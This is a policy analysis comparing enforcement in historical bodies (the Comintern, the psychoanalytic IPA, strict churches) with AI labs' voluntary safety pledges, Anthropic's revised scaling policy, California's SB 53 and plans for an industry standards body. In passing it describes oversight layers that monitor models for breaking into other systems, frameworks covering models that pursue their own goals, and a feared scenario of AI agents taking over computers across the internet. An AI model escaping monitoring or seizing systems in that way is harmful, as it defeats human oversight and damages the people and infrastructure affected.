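Experience could not easily discredit the conditions, because a defeat could be blamed on a party not being strict enough, whatever else had gone wrong. Hungary's communist government collapsed in August 1919 as Romanian troops advanced on Budapest, but Zinoviev attributed perhaps half of the outcome to the Hungarian communists' merger with moderate socialists.

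People who accepted the Comintern's conditions could still face new ones later. Ludovic-Oscar Frossard helped lead the French majority into the Comintern and became the new party's general secretary. In late 1922 the Comintern ordered French communists to leave the Freemasons and a human rights league. Frossard resigned in January 1923.

### Expelling Yugoslavia

Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943. Nine European communist parties formed a looser successor, the Cominform, in 1947, and it expelled the Yugoslav party on 28 June 1948. It charged the party with doctrinal errors, including nationalism and wrong policies towards peasants. The underlying dispute was about obedience to the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had pursued his own foreign policy and resisted Soviet control of his army and police. The other parties called on loyal Yugoslav communists to replace their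 leaders.

Tito survived because Yugoslavia's communists had taken power largely through their own army, and because Western governments supplied aid and loans when the Soviet bloc cut off trade. The West thus replaced the Soviet Union as a gatekeeper for Yugoslavia's economy. Tito also suppressed dissent himself, and his government imprisoned thousands of suspected Cominform supporters.

The expulsion had a greater effect on the parties that stayed. Over the next few years, communist governments in Hungary, Bulgaria and elsewhere tried their own senior members as alleged Titoists and executed several of them. Party leaders had to show Moscow they were loyal, and denouncing a colleague was the most visible way to do so. People in the wine-tasting experiment acted on a harmless form of the same motive when they criticised a dissenter in public to hide their own doubts.

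### Lacan and the fifty-minute session

The International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA), which Sigmund Freud and his colleagues founded in 1910, had milder penalties and a narrower rule. Trainee analysts had to undergo psychoanalysis with an approved training analyst, and the IPA expected several sessions a week of about 45 to 50 minutes each. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan ended sessions when he thought stopping would most help the patient, sometimes after only a few minutes.

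In 1953 Lacan and several colleagues left the main Paris society during a dispute over training and founded a new one, the Société Française de Psychanalyse. They discovered that by resigning they had also lost their IPA membership. The new society spent ten years trying to regain recognition, and IPA investigators interviewed its members about Lacan's methods. In August 1963 the IPA told the society to remove Lacan from its list of training analysts by the end of October. A majority of the society agreed that autumn, including some analysts Lacan had trained.

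Lacan compared this to an excommunication. His opponents set up another society in May 1964, and in June he founded his own school, soon called the École Freudienne de Paris. The IPA recognised his opponents' society the following year. It had asked its applicants to discipline one colleague, and their whole society split. French law did not restrict who could practise as a psychoanalyst, so Lacan kept his patients, his trainees and his audience. By the late 1970s his school had about 600 members.

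The IPA had reasons to penalise Lacan beyond enforcing conformity. Short sessions let him take on many more trainees than colleagues who kept to the standard length, which gave him unusual influence over the next generation of analysts. He had also assured colleagues that he would follow the rules, then kept his sessions short, and a professional body can reasonably penalise someone for breaking a promise about training.

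But the rule did require a particular method, and the IPA did not show that patients or trainees with shorter sessions did worse. It is harder to say whether the IPA resisted contrary evidence, because neither side had much evidence. An analysis can last for years, patients differ greatly, and analysts disagreed about what counted as a cure. No trial had compared fixed sessions with variable ones. In 2017 the IPA relaxed a related rule and began to allow three training sessions a week, where its main model had required at least four.

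Lacan's school developed an orthodoxy of its own. In 1967 he proposed a procedure called the "pass", in which candidates described their analysis to other members, who reported to a jury. Some senior colleagues objected and left in 1969 to found a separate group. Lacan dissolved the school in 1980, and his followers split into many more groups.

### What turns a rule into doctrine

The Comintern and the IPA both made applicants prove their loyalty by acting against someone else. This reveals more than a signature does, because someone who is pretending may hesitate to expel a friend. But willingness to punish is a poor guide to who will keep the standard. The test gives the wrong result for people like Serrati, who accepted the aims but thought the punishment unjust or unwise.

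Third-party conditions also spread a dispute to people who had no part in it. French analysts who wanted international recognition had to take a public position on Lacan, and Italian socialists had to take one on Turati. An AI safety body would have a similar effect if it required members to stop sharing research with a lab that had refused to join. A rule that governs only a member's own tests gives that member much less reason to take sides.

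Standards also harden into doctrine more easily when results are too slow or too vague to settle an argument. Whale scientists could count whales, and the formula they produced embarrassed governments that had promised to use it. Psychoanalysts had no equivalent measure, so the IPA could check whether a session lasted 50 minutes more easily than whether it helped. AI safety has both kinds of question. Evaluators can measure whether a safeguard stops a known attack, but a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe may go untested for years, while its supporters can credit it for each year without one.

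Control over newcomers then makes an orthodoxy last. The Comintern reserved two thirds of the top posts for people who had supported it early. The IPA let approved analysts train and judge the next generation, who had spent years and a lot of money on the approved method by the time they qualified. By contrast, countries could join the IWC without anyone's approval, and newcomers changed its purpose twice, first towards protection and then partly back. If an AI safety body certified auditors and let existing auditors choose who qualified, criticism of its tests might gradually disappear without anyone being punished for it.

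### The case for strictness

Strict demands can also make a group stronger. The economist Laurence Iannaccone developed the best-known version of this argument to explain why some churches with odd and demanding rules do well. Members of a church produce much of what they enjoy, such as singing, friendship and help in hard times. People who attend without contributing make the experience worse for everyone else. A church cannot easily measure enthusiasm, but it can require something visible, such as distinctive clothing or giving up alcohol. Half-hearted members leave because the burden of the rule outweighs what they gain from membership. *Sacrifice and stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) also applies the model to political parties, communes and work groups.

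Suppose six committed members each give a group ten hours a week and four half-committed members each give two, for an average of 6.8 hours. Let a committed member's benefit equal that average, and let a half-committed member, who turns up less, get a quarter of it, or 1.7. A dress rule that reduces everyone's benefit by 3 takes away more than the half-committed members gain, so they leave. The average rises to 10, and the committed members are left with 7, slightly more than the 6.8 they had before. If the rule reduced everyone's benefit by 4, they would be left with 6 and would have done better to tolerate the free riders.

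The argument matters for orthodoxies because the dress rule does nothing useful in itself. A group may benefit from a pointless rule as long as the rule screens people, so members may defend it even after evidence shows that it fails to achieve its official purpose. They may even be right that the group would be weaker without it.

The sociologist Gerald Marwell objected in 1996 that researchers still did not know whether strict churches were strong, much less why. In 2001 Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde attributed about three quarters of the shift from mainline to conservative Protestant churches in the United States to higher birth rates among conservative women. *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (2014) describes a qualification from McBride, who studied the Mormon church and argued that some free riding helps a church grow, because people who contribute little at first can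 become more involved later, as some players did in Charness and Yang's experiment.

The French communists' record does little to support strict standards. They took most of the Socialist Party's members at Tours, but by the early 1930s they were down to about 30,000 and the socialists had overtaken them. Government repression and unpopular instructions from Moscow contributed, so the 1920 conditions for joining the Communist International don't fully explain the decline.

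Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether demanding more sacrifices of members helped a commune last. Stricter religious communes lasted longer, but stricter secular ones did not. AI companies are more like the secular communes. Also, a careless lab is still dangerous after a safety body has screened it out.

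## How AI labs' shared commitments have changed and how far they are kept

Leading AI companies have made three main sets of shared safety promises to governments since 2023, none with a penalty for breaking them. In 2024 the companies agreed to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. The White House Accord of 2026 requires outside auditors to check each company's controls, but it does not include the 2024 commitment.

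| Pledge | Who made it | What they promised | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | To test models, protect them from theft and report on their risks | Whatever each company publishes |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later 20 | To publish safety frameworks and withhold models they cannot make safe enough | The published frameworks |
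| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's members | To share information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities | Very little, because members share it privately |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | To set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight | Audit results only if a company chooses to publish them |

### From the first White House pledge to the Accord

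The seven companies that signed in July 2023 promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangers. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

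Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore keep releasing models without being bound by them. In September 2023 the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

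The Seoul commitments went further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. But each company chose its own thresholds. Like the Kyoto Protocol's separate emissions targets, separate thresholds let reluctant parties join without weakening what the others did. They also let a company pick a threshold it never expected to reach.

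In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, who compete with one another, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals learn quickly what the others are doing. The agreement could help with that, although companies have commercial reasons to keep their most advanced work secret even from fellow members.

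There is no public record of the Forum suspending or expelling a member. The announcements in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* mention Amazon and Meta joining in May 2024 but no departures or disciplinary cases. The Forum could still have warned a member privately, as INPO does.

The Accord of September 2026 sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
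2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers requires a company to stop training a model or keep it off the market. PYMNTS notes that the Accord carries no penalties and does not make companies publish their audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company can therefore look for a lenient auditor, much as Lerner and Tirole's technology owners look for a friendly certifier. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the audits more demanding.

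According to the 3 December timetable that CNA reported, each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, when minimum standards for those controls are due, it also "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders should at least be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

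According to The National, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December at a reception attended by executives from several leading AI companies. The principles say that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape future regulation.

### How well companies kept the 2023 and 2024 promises

Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from the White House commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. For each of the 16 companies, they then looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came bottom with 13%.

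Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, or about 8 of the 48 available points. Eleven companies scored zero, but this means only that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how many promises companies broke.

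The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60%. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted some of the dirtier chemical firms. The Forum may have avoided this adverse selection because it admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines. But that rule would also have raised its members' scores, since the study counted only public documents. Its members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write these documents.

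The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, all from signatories, so 60% of the twenty signatories had published one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. But the companies that missed it faced no consequence. By contrast, the UN Global Compact, which is also voluntary, removes companies that fail to report.

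More than two years after Seoul, some signatories had still not published a full framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had published none. The index also recommended that the French company Mistral publish a full one. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

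| Company | Signed in Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

The seven signatories' grades range from the best to the worst, so signing is weak evidence of how careful a company is. Much of the evidence behind the grades comes from the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

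Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared the labs' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act, American rules for medical AI and the system of international nuclear inspections. Rost rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six qualities. One was accountability, meaning that an independent body can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The American medical regulator did well on accountability because it can recall a product or withdraw its approval, while nobody has a comparable power under the White House or Seoul commitments.

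Rost says the labs' commitments have the weakest institutional design of the six cases but govern the most capable AI systems in practice. One person made all 36 ratings, and six cases are too few to show whether advanced AI is inherently hard to oversee or the labs designed a weak system for themselves.

### How the promise to stop became conditional

The index's reviewers were most critical of a change in the companies' own frameworks. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. The wording of the frameworks bears this out for the first three, and the change happened gradually:

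- In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.
- In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.
- In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to say that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.
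- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its general pledge to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors are doing.

So a shared standard became weaker without a vote by any coordinating body. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion as competition grew. Either way, none of them had to persuade the other Seoul signatories, who had all promised to withhold models they could not make safe enough.

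*Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions for using OpenAI's clause. The company must confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 10 on some scale and a rival released a comparable model with safeguards at 4, that condition alone would allow OpenAI to drop to 5. The third condition is the main limit on such a reduction, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

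By mid-2026, Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and the risks of using models inside the company, but it had also made the framework's promises more conditional. The index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the approval of its top executives. At OpenAI, they objected that the leadership could overrule the internal safety advisory group.

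### Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The measures came in levels, called AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic had never fully defined the highest levels. When it replaced this system in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

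1. Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
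3. No single company might be able to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the remaining levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly dropping a promise is more honest than quietly making it meaningless, and outsiders can see exactly what Anthropic gave up. The members of the whaling commission, by contrast, left their promise of a scientific review in the text.

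The three reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to measure danger differently, but not to let a company's response depend on its rivals. Anthropic defends the second change with a separate argument about collective action. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

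The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits Anthropic to delays in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. This means roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that would double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
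| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The third situation, which the policy does not list, covers whatever the other two leave out, and it is the one in which a race would be most dangerous. If Anthropic had five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its safety measures were strong, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33%. The promise has the same weakness as weakest-link safety, because one careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from it.

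A conditional promise can still be useful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, each firm would slow down if it could be sure that the other would too. If every leading lab adopted Anthropic's second promise and let outsiders verify its safeguards, none would need to fear being the only one to wait. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. So far the labs have not agreed on the details, and their proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

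### Rules that became stricter

Anthropic has also added obligations to its policy. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. It must hire a third party about once a year to check whether the company followed its procedures. Since April 2026, a trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission has had the power to request an outside review and the duty to approve the reviewers.

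These rules mostly require disclosure, whereas the old pledge limited what the company could do. Anthropic has already loosened some of them. In July 2026 it stopped giving unredacted risk reports to all its regular-clearance staff, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. It said its growth and the sensitivity of some information made this necessary.

Labs can also change a rule just before it applies. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time. Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk because so few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but the judgment would have been more convincing from an outside body.

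Anthropic has also made some of its plans public goals. It grades itself on them and does not treat them as binding. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did so in October 2026, almost three months early. Chemical firms in Responsible Care also graded themselves, but a goal this specific gives outsiders more to question than a statement that the company takes security seriously.

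Companies can act more strictly than they promise. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment first. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and the company's newly listed shares rose 8%. Many things move a share price, but the delay at least did not cause a fall that day.

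After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It also began rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both companies chose to pause and can resume at any time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the risk as a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

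### When a state can enforce a company's own promises

California has started to build such a replacement from the companies' frameworks. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that covers topics such as danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

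The law lets each company decide how safe its models have to be, then penalizes the company if it breaks its own commitments. A developer that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk. Suppose a company wants outsiders to test every new model before release, but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will miss a test. If it promises the tests in its legally required framework, it faces an expected penalty of up to $100,000 a year. If it promises only to "consider" outside testing, it faces no penalty for missing one.

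These sums are tiny for a leading lab. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in $1 million in about ten minutes. A public lawsuit over a safety failure would probably worry its directors more than the fine. Federal regulators may also act against companies that deceive the public about their promises. The law lets a company weaken its framework, but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

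Anthropic and OpenAI now cover their legal obligations in documents separate from their safety policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

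This is what one would expect if companies wanted to make ambitious promises that the state could not enforce. An innocent explanation is that each law has its own definitions, and a single document that satisfied all of them would be hard to read. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy less than two months after the California law took effect, but it did not give legal risk as a reason, and the timing alone proves little. A court ruling on whether a promise in the voluntary document also counted would show how much the separation protects the companies.

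Laws like California's SB 53 can still raise the minimum standard. SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to have a framework, whereas companies faced no penalty for ignoring the Seoul commitments. New York has passed a similar law. GovAI credits the companies' voluntary frameworks with laying the foundation for these laws and for the EU's rules, so the early promises had an effect even where companies later weakened them.

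### Have capability thresholds become an orthodoxy?

Capability thresholds come closest to meeting the first of the three conditions for an orthodoxy, a required belief or method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed that developers decide in advance which abilities would trigger which safeguards. Anthropic adopted the idea in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. The Seoul commitments then required thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum published several papers on how to set them, and California wrote thresholds into law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still credits METR's proposal.

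A method that one non-profit proposed in 2023 had thus become a legal requirement for the largest developers by 2026. But companies choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and one that preferred a different approach could probably satisfy the law with a few loosely worded thresholds.

The index comes closer to requiring a belief. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The index's reviewers criticised Mistral's leaders for playing those risks down. A company that took every precaution but thought extinction was far-fetched would lose marks. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such a ban, so its index partly measures how far companies agree with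 the institute, as well as how safe they are.

Mistral is the clearest dissenter. After coming last, it told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, so safeguards that rely on monitoring customers are less useful to it. The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework after promising one in Seoul. Its only known penalty was a bad grade and the resulting publicity.

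Anthropic also departed from the accepted method when it stopped defining future safeguards as fixed levels. It now asks whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. But Anthropic kept the highest grade in the index and has not withdrawn from anything it signed. Most of the criticism was about the weaker pledge to pause, which could lead to real harm, rather than the change of method.

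*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this sort of reaction has a downside. Its author says they would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if they had expected people to treat every later change as suspect. They want critics to judge each revision on its merits, which would make it hard to change good policies for bad reasons without making every change hard.

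That worry is fair about tests and thresholds, because nobody in 2023 knew how to measure these dangers well. It is weaker about the promise to pause, which a company makes so that it will be hard to abandon under competitive pressure. If critics were equally relaxed about every revision, rivals would have no reason to rely on that promise.

The thresholds have so far changed in response to evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the levels it had first set were dangerous enough to justify that response. It has since revised its threshold for automated AI research several times. The Seoul companies have been freer to rewrite their rules than the analysts who trained under the IPA, and the greater danger has been that they do so too easily.

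Some people have faced pressure for speaking out, but not for doubting the shared standards. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. A safety body could require its members to make the same promise, which would protect people who think its rules are too weak, but those who think they are too strict would need similar protection.

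## AI companies that declined, left or opposed common enforcement

Members were leaving the Partnership on AI years before anyone proposed penalties for breaking its standards. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and campaign groups. It publishes guidance but cannot punish companies that ignore it.

Baidu, a search company and the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, left in mid-2020. The reported reason was the cost of membership, though relations between China and the United States were also getting worse. Baidu said it still shared the partnership's aims and was discussing renewing its membership. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October. It said that campaign groups had a shrinking role and that it had not seen the partnership change how companies behaved. It also wanted a ban on facial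 recognition that enables mass surveillance, a position the partnership had not taken.

Access Now left because the partnership asked too little of companies. Greenpeace International had left the Forest Stewardship Council in 2018 for a similar reason. Both departures fit Hirschman's worry that the most demanding members leave first. Neither Baidu nor Access Now left in response to a penalty or founded a rival.

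xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in July 2023, the same month as the Frontier Model Forum, and there is no public sign that it has ever joined. Musk's long feud with OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, may have made membership unattractive, but that is a guess. xAI did sign the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, so it has not rejected every shared promise.

### The EU code of practice

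The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to show they meet those duties. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright terms overreached. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code.

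Meta was still bound by the law after it refused the code. A company that stays out must show in some other way that it complies, and the European Commission can fine it if it doesn't. Refusal therefore had milder consequences than it would for an American brokerage, which cannot trade with the public outside FINRA, but more serious ones than staying out of the Frontier Model Forum, which has no legal consequences.

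xAI's partial signature is informative because it accepted the chapter most concerned with catastrophic risk. Had the code been a single package, xAI might have refused everything over copyright. A body that divides its standard into chapters can keep reluctant companies for the parts that matter most to safety, but it also lets companies skip whichever parts they find expensive.

### Two plans for common enforcement

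On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. His plan, set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, has two stages. At first, labs would voluntarily share their most capable models with the body for testing, for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

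The second stage would add a penalty that the first stage lacks, the loss of access to the American market. The body would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it would regularly update. The rules could cover any frontier model, open or closed, from any country, and would exempt all others. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

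Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so developers could not train their models to pass. Involving labs early might prevent the kind of dispute over control that split the DNA suppliers, but it would also give the first members a chance to write tests that suit them.

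Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted penalties to start sooner than under Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Amodei's preferred regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a government agency that could block model releases from the day it opened.

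In September Amodei published a broader plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while dealing with the problem of verifying it.

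Amodei's plan would slow development without halting it. He saw it as urgent partly because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first step matters most for enforcement because it shortens the time a lab can cheat unnoticed. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, if evaluators found a breach within a month instead of a year, the cheating lab's lead would shrink from six months of progress to about two weeks.

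The second step is harder to carry out. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself without human control, and regulate the pace of frontier development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz also writes that evaluators were not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, partly because the labs had trade secrets to protect. If so, even a company that volunteers for inspection may narrow its promise within months when no one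 can hold it to the original terms.

### How SAFA took shape

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

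The companies had first hoped for a body under federal oversight. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House was reviewing a plan in July that was based on FINRA and developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The plan stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support inside the administration for a draft executive order. 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

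Both explanations could be right, and neither account shows how much the two executives' opposition mattered. If their opposition was decisive, it removed the government backing that could have made expulsion from the new body damaging.

The labs went ahead without that backing. 李 reports that SAFA would have four main functions:

- It would support outside testing of models before their release.
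- It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises.
- It would accredit independent auditors.

The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources. The founders had also not decided who could join. The first round of assessments was likely to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough.

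Reports on the plan mention no penalties, but SAFA could gain some indirect power by accrediting auditors. The White House Accord requires its signatories to hire outside auditors without specifying which ones are acceptable. If the government, insurers or large customers accepted only SAFA-approved auditors, SAFA could influence companies that never joined it.

The working group considered former advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden for senior posts at SAFA, and Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation group METR, as a scientific adviser, although it had not approached everyone on its list. METR proposed the capability thresholds that labs now use, and Amodei named it as a possible embedded evaluator. Its expertise would be valuable, but if SAFA relied on METR to design the method, check the labs and advise on the standard, fewer people would be likely to challenge that method.

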